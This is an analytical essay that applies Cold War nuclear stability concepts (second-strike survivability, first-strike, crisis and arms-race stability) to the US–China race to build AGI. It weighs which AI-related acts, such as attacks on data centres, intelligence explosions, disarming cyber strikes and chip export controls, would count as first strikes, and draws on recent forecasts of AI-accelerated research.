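# First-Strike, Crisis and Arms-Race Stability in the Race to Build AGI

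## What stability meant in nuclear strategy

Strategic stability exists when rivals have little incentive to attack first or to build up forces against each other. American strategists developed the idea between about 1958 and 1961, while the United States and the Soviet Union were arming themselves with long-range missiles, and officials and analysts used it for decades afterwards to judge new weapons and proposed treaties. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. For example, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race towards still more capable AI could give one nuclear power a reason to attack another's data centres.

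The nuclear idea was narrower than peace, and it had very little to do with friendship. It began as a worry about surprise attack.

### The power to strike second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued that an attacker is deterred by the force its victim will still have after the attack. A state therefore needs the means for a second strike, which is retaliation after being attacked. Wohlstetter thought that most people who wrote about nuclear weapons at the time were badly wrong to believe that a big war was close to impossible because either superpower could ruin the other.

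Wohlstetter disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that aggression would still be folly if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He replied that even if the bombers were on ten separate bases, each in a shelter that would fail only inside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack that ten thousand missiles would make possible was about one in a million. The defender could not solve this simply by buying more bombers, because a squadron with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps sixteen million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

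Surviving a first strike was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force also has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. It has to clear all six, and a measure that helps with one often makes another harder. Submarines are easy to hide but hard to communicate with. Small missiles are easy to move and disperse, but their small warheads are less effective against shelters. Five half-megaton warheads would kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but killing as many would take about sixty if the inhabitants had decent shelters, and possibly more than a thousand if the shelters were in deep rock. A force is therefore survivable if enough of it outlasts a first strike to do what deterrence needs, and how much is enough also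 depends on everything that happens after the strike.

Wohlstetter also treated deterrence as a comparison of risks. A Soviet leader would weigh the danger of attacking against the danger of waiting. Waiting could look terrible if he faced a lost war on the periphery, revolt in the satellite states, or an American attack that seemed to be coming anyway. If each side could destroy the other's retaliatory forces with an opening blow, they would be like two gunmen in a Western, and neither could reasonably hope to survive except by shooting first.

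The best-known illustration of this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The fear is dangerous because shooting first gives an advantage. If both men were certain to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by shooting first. Schelling (1958) had earlier analysed this mutual fear mathematically in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*.

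Two sides can match each other weapon for weapon and still be in the gunmen's position, so equal numbers do not ensure stability. Schelling therefore counted the weapons that would survive an attack. By that measure, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive.

Strategists distinguish attacks on forces (counterforce) from attacks on cities (countervalue). Schelling pointed out that a weapon good only for killing civilians, the worst kind by ordinary moral standards, gives its owner no reason to strike first, because it cannot stop the other side from hitting back. By contrast, an accurate missile that can destroy other missiles is most valuable when fired first. The same reasoning favours defending missiles over defending cities, which reverses the usual view. A system with an even chance of saving Chicago from a single large bomb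 offers the city poor protection, but one that saves half of the retaliatory missiles may be more than enough to make an attack pointless. On this view, stable deterrence is a modern exchange of hostages, and it works only while each side's civilians stay exposed to attack.

### An aim for rivals who stay rivals

If weapons can by themselves create a reason for war, two enemies share an interest in having weapons that don't. Schelling and Morton Halperin, an arms-control scholar, based a policy on this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They held that military technology was one of the main influences on how likely war was, and that the two superpowers were to some extent trapped by it. They saw arms control as a way for potential enemies to cooperate over their military forces without ending their hostility. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reports that the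 book reached members of the incoming Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argues that governments can agree on arms measures without trusting each other, and that the right measure might be more arms, fewer arms or different ones. The older tradition of disarmament had assumed that agreement needed trust and that fewer weapons meant more safety. Open distrust might even help, because governments that pretend to trust each other find it hard to think clearly about what they have in common. Spending on buried missiles, or on a force slow enough to wait out a false alarm, could make both sides safer while increasing the defence budget.

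The rivals also did not have to sign anything. Schelling thought that the United States and the Soviet Union already observed unwritten traffic rules for patrolling bombers. In 1960 both were also refraining from nuclear tests without a formal agreement, each apparently on the understanding that it would resume if the other did. He acknowledged that deciding whether a given weapon is stabilising takes a good deal of analysis, and that the answer goes out of date. A reconnaissance satellite may provide reassuring warning one year and supply an attacker with targets the next.

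Some of this quickly became official language. In his 1961 budget message, Kennedy promised that "sufficient retaliatory forces will be able to survive a first strike". The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) later ranked the passage among the most authoritative statements of US deterrence policy. By August 1961, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool was treating the argument as familiar. In the usual account, de Sola Pool (1961) wrote in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, "the soft first-strike weapons are the villains of the piece". Wohlstetter had already identified two such weapons, the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was placing in Europe. They were close enough to the Soviet Union to be well suited to a surprise attack but too exposed to survive one, so he thought they might do more to provoke an attack than to deter it.

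### First-strike, crisis and arms-race stability

Analysts came to use "stability" for at least three conditions, and much confusion comes from running them together.

First-strike stability is a property of the forces. It holds when neither side's forces would leave it much better off for striking first than for taking the first blow. Anyone with good figures for warheads, accuracy and basing can estimate it without knowing the mood in either capital. (A RAND study used the term more broadly, for the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack over some period such as the next hundred years. That likelihood depends on politics and luck too, so it is much harder to estimate.)

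Crisis stability holds when the fear and time pressure of a crisis do not push either side into striking. It depends on people and procedures as well as weapons. Wohlstetter's discussion of bomber alerts shows how it can vary while the aircraft and bases stay the same. Under the "fail-safe" rule, bombers that take off on an ambiguous warning turn back unless they receive an order to continue. Under the opposite rule, they continue unless somebody recalls them, so a false alarm combined with a few broken radios could lead a handful of aircraft to start a war on their own.

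Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises. It holds when neither side has a strong incentive to expand its forces in response to the other's. Lewis Fry Richardson had described such build-ups with equations decades before Schelling gave a simpler example, in which each side feels reasonably secure as long as its rival has no more than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest level if each can see what the other has and is building. Without that information, each may feel obliged to build without limit to counter a lead that does not exist.

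A nuclear balance can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. A treaty that left both sides with a handful of missiles would stop the buildup, but it might make a first strike more tempting, because a government that hid a few extra missiles could disarm its rival. Two very large, well-protected arsenals may be safe from a first strike while their owners keep adding to them for years.

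Strategists also distinguish between two motives for striking first. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the other side is about to attack, like the householder who shoots because the burglar's hand has moved. It attacks preventively when it wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Crisis stability mostly concerns preemption. A state can be tempted to attack preventively even when there is no crisis and its forces are safe, because it expects to fall behind. Writers on AI often blur this distinction. Katzke and Futerman, for example, call an attack on a rival's unfinished AI project preemptive, but by the strategists' definition it would be preventive, since the project's owner is not about to attack anyone.

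### One hundred missiles a side

To illustrate first-strike stability, suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it.

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has to fire all 100 of its missiles to target every silo. On average, the attack destroys 80 of the victim's missiles and leaves 20. The attacker has none left, so it has lost more missiles than its enemy.

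If every missile instead carries ten warheads that can fly to separate targets, the attacker can aim two at each silo. If their failures are independent, both miss with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 4 of the 100 missiles survive. The attack uses 200 warheads, which is 20 missiles, and the attacker keeps 80 in reserve. Each missile used in the attack now destroys 4.8 enemy missiles on average, up from 0.8, even though neither side has more missiles and the warheads are no more accurate. Each missile is also a better target, because destroying it eliminates ten warheads.

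In this second case, the side that strikes first ends with 80 missiles and the other side with 4. Those 4 missiles carry 40 warheads and could still do appalling damage, so a calm leader might think it mad to attack. But the attacker's remaining 800 warheads threaten the victim's cities, so the victim has to consider whether to fire back at all. A frightened leader who thinks war is coming whatever he does will look mainly at whether he ends up with 80 missiles or 4.

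Schelling did a similar calculation in 1960 for missiles with one warhead each, and found the result reassuring. He supposed that each missile had an even chance of destroying another, and that the victim needed 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately. To leave the victim with fewer than 100, an attacker would need a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Large equal arsenals therefore looked safer than small ones, because a side that fell slightly behind had no need to panic, and a side that cheated would have to cheat on a huge scale to gain a decisive advantage. Missiles with ten warheads each remove much of this safety, because 2,400 warheads fit on 240 missiles. If both sides have 800 missiles, an attack that would have taken three times the attacker's whole force now takes less than a third of it.

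The ten-warhead missiles could instead be on submarines, 20 to a boat, with four of the five boats at sea. The 0.8 probability of destroying a silo assumed that the attacker knew its position, but the attacker doesn't know the position of a well-hidden submarine. It can destroy the boat in port with a single missile, but it can't reach the other 80 missiles and their 800 warheads, so firing more would only use up its own missiles.

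| Where the victim's 100 missiles are | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos, one warhead per missile | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Silos, ten warheads per missile | 20 | about 4 | 80 |
| Submarines, ten warheads per missile | 1 | 80 | 99 |

In the submarine case, the attacker still ends with more missiles, but it has gained almost nothing by striking first and now faces 800 warheads. The outcome now depends on whether the attacker can find the boats rather than on the number of warheads per missile, and each boat it finds and sinks destroys 20 missiles. This is why Schelling wrote that the US Navy should search hard for ways to detect submarines and at the same time hope that none existed. He did not want the United States to be the only country with invulnerable submarines, since a Soviet leader who feared for his own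 missiles would have more reason to fire them. He also saw an advantage in the inaccuracy of early submarine missiles, which could threaten cities but not silos.

Thirty years later the two governments adopted something close to this view. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*. They would seek strategic stability through agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive arms. Katzke and Futerman call the statement the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date, and they highlight the priority it gives to "highly survivable systems", such as submarines at sea.

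### Whether the superpowers wanted it

Governments that sign such a statement may still prefer an advantage when they can get one. In an essay for a spring 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on Schelling, the Johns Hopkins historian Gavin concludes that American leaders were always ambivalent about strategic stability and never stopped trying to escape vulnerability.

His strongest evidence is what the United States bought after 1972. That year the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement limiting offensive missiles, which admirers of arms control regard as the great achievement of stability thinking. The United States then spent enormous sums on the MX missile, the submarine-launched Trident D-5, the Pershing II and the B-1 bomber. It prized accuracy, speed and stealth, the qualities needed to attack an enemy's forces. Declassified records show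 that Richard Nixon, who signed for the United States, wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the core of the stability argument. The Soviets found it bizarre to call a defensive system destabilising.

Gavin attributes this ambivalence to American goals. A modest second-strike force was enough to protect American territory, but the United States also wanted to protect West Germany, and above all West Berlin, against larger conventional armies, which meant threatening to use nuclear weapons first. That guarantee depended, in effect, on some instability. If both superpowers had secure second-strike forces, the threat became hard to believe, and West Germans who stopped believing it might want a bomb of their own.

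Gavin is right that Schelling's July 1961 memo to Kennedy on the Berlin crisis is hard to reconcile with *Strategy and Arms Control*, which came out the same year. The memo treated nuclear weapons as instruments of bargaining, to be judged by how well they managed risk and hardly at all by the targets they destroyed. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later explained what was wrong with this approach. If one side fires three weapons as a message, the other may reply with six and receive twelve back, until one side decides to stop sending messages and take the advantages of a first strike.

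Gavin also thinks the strategists learned the wrong history. They had Pearl Harbor in mind when they imagined an attack without warning, but Washington had been making demands that all sides knew were likely to lead to war with Japan, and only the place of the attack was a real surprise. Their fear that mobilisation timetables could force unwilling governments into war came from 1914, where most historians now see deliberate political choices. Gavin reports no consensus on arms races, though he notes that the fiercest one of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, did not end in a war between them. He also quotes the arms-control scholar James Acton's remark that proponents of stability have never managed to agree on a single definition of it.

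Gavin's argument is persuasive as an account of what governments wanted, at least for the American side, where most of his evidence lies. It is a weaker objection to the concept of stability. Wars before 1945 are a poor guide to weapons that can disarm a country within an hour, and Gavin himself grants that the fear of surprise attack was understandable at the time. A state that buys first-strike weapons to gain an advantage is accepting the instability that follows from the missile arithmetic, not showing that the arithmetic is wrong. But the history does rule out the assumption that rivals will choose stability once they understand it. Gavin extends this warning to AI, arguing that what states want to do with a new technology may matter more than which technologies they have.

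### What the contestants in an AI race are building

The AI race has its own vocabulary, and five of its terms matter from the start.

AGI requires breadth as much as high ability, so a program that plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else is nowhere near it. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from developing it first, in which case coming second would be a setback rather than a catastrophe.

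Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman focus on it because it offers the clearest case for a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. They add that the leap in military capability would have to be very fast, because rivals with their own projects could keep up with a gradual one.

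Compute is the chips and electricity used to train and run AI models. It is the part of the race most like missiles, because chips have owners and the large data centres that house them use a lot of power and stay in one place.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with 25,000 chips and methods four times as efficient has the same effective compute as one with 100,000 of the same chips, but an outsider who counted only chips would think the second was far ahead. Better methods can also spread through published papers, departing employees or theft.

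Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Training may occupy a huge data centre for months, but anyone with access to the finished file can copy it in far less time. Someone who steals a copy has the model without having paid for the training, although running it still takes compute. The owner still has the original, which would not be true of a stolen missile.

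## Deciding what would count as a first strike

A first strike is harder to identify in the race to build AGI than in nuclear war, where one side's missiles destroy the other's before they are launched. An analyst could reasonably apply the term to any of five acts: attacking the rival's AI programme, starting an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI does the research that improves AI), using a finished AI system to disarm the rival, striking its nuclear forces with AI's help, and cutting off its supply of chips. A measure that guards against one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

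The example of 100 missiles a side gives four criteria for a first strike. The attack is sudden, so the victim has no time to hide its forces or build more. It disarms the victim by destroying most of its weapons. It also prevents retaliation, which is a separate criterion because an attack that destroys most of the victim's missiles still fails if the victim fires the rest. An attack that only blocked the order to fire would prevent retaliation, at least for a while, without destroying any weapons. Finally, going first is better than going second, which is why Schelling's householder shoots.

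Real attacks often have only some of the features of a first strike. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor was sudden and crippled a battle fleet, but it did not stop the United States from fighting back. The AI-related actions that might count as first strikes also have only some of these features.

| Candidate | Sudden? | Disarms? | Forestalls retaliation? | Going first beats going second? | Verdict |
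|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the rival's AI programme | Can be | Only of weapons it does not have yet | No | Hardly; it pays the side that is behind | Preventive attack |
| Starting an intelligence explosion | Perhaps, over months | Not by itself | Only if the rival runs out of time | Yes, if the lead lasts | Development acting as the strike |
| Using a finished system to disarm the rival | Yes, if it is software | Yes, if it works | Only if it also stops nuclear retaliation | Yes | A true first strike, if such a system can exist |
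| AI-assisted strike on nuclear forces | Yes | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works | Yes | The original nuclear first strike |
| Export controls on chips | No | No | No | Slightly | Peaceful competition |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Sudden start, slow effect | No | No | Depends on who needs the chips more | Act of war, preventive if AI is the motive |

### Attacking the rival's AI programme

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, discusses this case at length in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The targets might be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, and the methods could range from missile strikes to sabotage that the victim never notices. Mueller calls all of this "preventive attack" and considers it the path to war most relevant to the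 AGI race.

Even if such an attack succeeds completely, it does not disarm the rival, which loses the AI it would have had in a few years but keeps its missiles, submarines and aircraft. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was an attack of this kind, but Iraq, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Going first also gains the attacker little. If one side destroys the other's data centres, the victim can still use its intact forces to destroy the attacker's, so both end up without data centres whoever began. This exchange benefits the state that was losing the race, which Mueller remarks might happily trade its rook for an opponent's queen. If the leader's programme is worth 100 on some scale and the follower's 60, and an exchange of attacks reduces both to 20, the follower has closed a gap of 40. It would have closed the gap just as well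 by striking second, so it has a motive to start the exchange but no need to hurry to strike before the leader does.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), doubts that China or the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is his objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, and add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a preventive attack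 would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

An attack on a rival's AI programme would be preemptive only if the rival had finished a system that could disarm its enemies and was about to use it. Someone who regards the start of an intelligence explosion as itself the first strike would apply the term earlier, to attacks that others would call preventive. The label matters because, as Mueller notes, a preemptive war may be legal, whereas a preventive one usually isn't.

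### Starting an intelligence explosion

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the strongest case for treating development as a strike. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He credits the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. If military technology advanced by ten years every year, a country would need to be only two or three years ahead to have a lead of that size.

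He even thinks that in a rapid explosion a lead of mere months could be decisive. Faster research alone wouldn't make it so. Suppose one country is six months ahead, its AI multiplies the pace of its research by ten, and the follower's AI does the same for the follower six months later. By then the leader has done five years of work at the old pace, which is a large advantage but much smaller than the one in the Gulf War. His claim therefore also assumes that AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it during those months, and that the leader can turn the difference into power almost at once, for example through hacking.

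If Aschenbrenner is right that going first matters enormously, an intelligence explosion has the fourth mark more clearly than any other candidate. It lacks the second altogether, because it takes place on a country's own computers and destroys nothing of the rival's. It can forestall retaliation only by giving the rival less time to react. Mazarr uses this point to argue that a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent the attack.

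In the nuclear rivalry, building a missile and firing it were separate acts, usually years apart, and a government that saw its rival building could build too. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and the Soviet Union still got its bomb. The nearest nuclear parallel to an intelligence explosion is what arms controllers call breakout, a dash past treaty limits before the other side can respond. Aschenbrenner borrows the term and expects any agreement to restrain AI to fail because each side would fear such a dash by the other. But in an intelligence explosion the weapon, if AI is one, improves itself between the decision to build it and the decision to use it, which missiles can't do, and the decision to build it may be the one that settles the outcome.

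An intelligence explosion may begin without a government deciding to start one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That threshold includes capability growing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. A company can cross it for commercial reasons, without intending harm to any state. A strategist in Beijing who counts an intelligence explosion as a first strike would have to believe that a private firm can launch a first strike without a government's order.

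### Using a finished system to disarm the rival

In his March 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) said that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". The testimony drew on a paper he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published that February. His example was a capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists had used "splendid" for a first strike that leaves the victim with nothing to fire back, and in Mitre's version the victim cannot retaliate with a cyberattack of its own.

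Such a weapon would have all four marks within cyber warfare, but outside it the weapon would lack the third. A country that can no longer hack back may still have nuclear-armed submarines. Unless the same attack also kept its nuclear forces from firing, the attacker would have provoked a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Other suggestions go well beyond hacking. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) lists the usual ones: a fully disarming cyberattack, sensing that makes the battlefield or the enemy's nuclear arsenal transparent, and an AI that can outthink and outpace human fighters or politicians. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, gives four powers that AGI's advocates expect it to confer. One, irresistible offensive force, would certainly qualify as a first strike. Another, an impenetrable defence against nuclear attack, is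 not a strike, but it would supply the missing third mark to whoever had one. The other two, explosive economic growth and the manipulation of a rival's politics, might change the balance of power profoundly, but it is hard to see either happening overnight.

Requiring a first strike to be sudden rules out more weapons than people tend to notice. Fleets of drones or interceptor missiles need factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume, expects long lags between an AI's idea for a weapon and a military that can use it, because design, production and training involve thousands of small decisions. Software needs much less of this work, so a cyber weapon is the only familiar candidate that could plausibly go from discovery to use before a rival noticed.

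It is also the candidate that Weisiger finds most plausible, but he still doubts that it would disarm anyone. Russia is a capable cyber power with every reason to use its full capability against Ukraine, yet its attacks have not disabled Ukrainian society. The most important systems can also be physically disconnected from outside networks. He thinks that an AI might well fight better in cyberspace than any human service does and still fall far short of leaving its enemy defenceless. But the failure of human hackers in Ukraine is weak evidence about what a far more capable AI could find. The sceptics have a stronger argument in the attacker's own uncertainty. A disarming attack has to work the first time against systems that nobody can rehearse on, so a leader would have to trust an untested weapon with his country's survival.

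### Striking nuclear forces with AI's help

An AI-assisted strike on nuclear forces would meet every criterion for a first strike if it worked. It is the strike that Wohlstetter and Schelling worried about, with better means of finding the targets. Situational Awareness argues that superintelligence would make it work, while Fearon thinks that even superintelligence probably wouldn't give an attacker enough confidence to try. Which view is right depends on how the defender arranges its forces.

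Unlike a wonder weapon, this candidate may not require very advanced AI. A modest improvement in tracking submarines or mobile launchers would help an attacker, and a country could achieve that without AGI. The danger can therefore begin before anyone wins the race, and it would remain if the race stopped. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of such a strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

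### Cutting off chips

Export controls do not fit the idea of a first strike well. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep China behind. But governments announce controls publicly, the controls take years to have their full effect, and chips already in Chinese data centres keep running. China can also adapt. Situational Awareness estimated in 2024 that Huawei's own AI chip gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent from Nvidia, the leading American designer. It also argued that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. China could also use better algorithms to make up for having fewer or weaker chips.

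Mueller's definition of preventive attack excludes the "tools of normal peaceful competition", so export controls are not even preventive attack. The Chinese government may well see them as an attempt to keep China down permanently, and it has some reason to, but trying to keep a rival down is different from trying to disarm it. Export controls therefore belong with the pressures that drive an arms race.

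A blockade of Taiwan would be far more serious, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from there and a blockade is conventionally an act of war. But it would affect an AI programme slowly. A country that has a million advanced chips and expects to buy another million over the following year would still have its first million when the blockade began, and would end the year with half the chips it had expected. If an intelligence explosion could run mainly on existing chips, the blockade would come too late to stop it.

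Tighter export controls also give Beijing less to lose from a blockade of Taiwan. To the extent that the controls already keep China from buying Taiwan's best chips, a blockade would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. China wanted control of Taiwan long before the island's chip factories became important, and AI is unlikely to be the main reason for a war there. An AI race is more likely to contribute in the way Rendall and colleagues describe, by worsening existing tensions and making a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Mueller adds that once such a war had begun, whatever its cause, either side might attack the other's AI industry to coerce or weaken its opponent.

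### Whether there is a moment at which going first matters

Two of the five candidates, the intelligence explosion and the wonder weapon, are specific to advanced AI and would reward whoever moved first. Both assume that somebody gets far ahead too quickly for rivals to respond, which Mazarr thinks will not happen.

He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with no single threshold that anyone could recognise. He also expects it to be jagged, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and lagging in others. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complicated and subject to chance for greater intelligence to translate directly into results. Even where the gains are real, someone has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods, which may take years. And he thinks true superintelligence will probably need new approaches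 to training beyond today's language models, so progress will come by several routes at different speeds. If all this is right, neither country will ever face a rival with an advantage in everything at once, and at no point will striking first or finishing first win the contest.

Mazarr concedes that leaders who believe in a sudden leap may act on that belief even if it is false, and that his picture "could all change" if a single profound threshold appears.

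New evidence about speed came nine months later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck to another year of acceleration.

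The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

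Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. As recently as August, the most bullish of them put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

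METR's report was their biggest reason. They calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November 2026. They then extended several recent trends to estimate when AI would become a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation speeds up further automation, gives a median of February 2027 when it must match the 1.7-fold figure, and a later date when it must also match the smaller speed-up they estimate for May.

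The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on a few months of data, much of it from one company. The group's judgement has also changed a lot in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The November update puts the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. These are different measures, but a forecast that moves so much because of one report could move back because of another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, but insists that any plan that assumes more time is a bad one. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

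This seriously weakens one part of Mazarr's argument. He expected the process to take a long time and require new methods, but recent evidence shows existing methods getting faster. His point about thresholds holds up better. Mowshowitz, who expects the process to be fast, agrees that self-improvement has no exact starting moment, though he finds it useful to identify a point by which it has clearly begun. A thousand small steps can also happen within a few months, and a rival 600 steps behind will not be reassured that each step was small.

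METR did not measure the delays between research and military power. If research moves twice as fast, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, which is not enough to disarm a rival. To get that far, the leader would have to keep extending its lead and stop rivals from copying its work. Lifland and colleagues themselves think that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model weights, in which case the advantage of going first might last only until the theft. The most defensible position is therefore that there could be a period when going first matters, that it would probably begin in software and cyber operations, and that neither side could say with confidence when it had begun. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", so two governments looking at the same programme may disagree about whether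 that period has begun.

Leaders' beliefs about such a window may affect stability before the truth about it does. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mazarr reports that neither government seemed to think this way in early 2026. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay there, and most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which applying AI mattered as much as inventing it. He wrote this before the METR findings, and views formed when progress was slower may not last. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a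 more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

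## Checking whether nuclear retaliation would survive a rival's AI lead

A state that reaches AGI first gains much less if its rivals can still destroy its cities. The value of winning the race therefore depends largely on whether AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, so it makes sense to ask that question early. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that it matters more than who gets AGI first.

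If nuclear arsenals remain survivable, Goldstein and Salib write, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". If the United States lost, it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and a China with AGI could expect to win a conventional fight there. The United States would lose its power to police the globe, but it could still defend its own territory. If AGI breaks deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect trouble whoever wins, because states would take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. One might give more people the authority to launch, in case drones killed the president. Another might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. A third might threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile and bring on a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

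Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, explains why a surviving arsenal limits the winner so much. Before nuclear weapons, the bigger and more skilful side usually won a war between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea would be about as hard to invade as it is now.

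### What a disarming strike needs all at once

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to do. It must stop the victim from launching on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before any land. It must destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles the victim still launches. Its leaders must also overcome their horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks very accurate missiles with small warheads might weaken this horror by reducing the deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

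The attacker has to carry out the military tasks almost simultaneously, since the rival can retaliate with any weapons that survive. A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders might give the attacker some time, but Fearon expects any such effect to be temporary.

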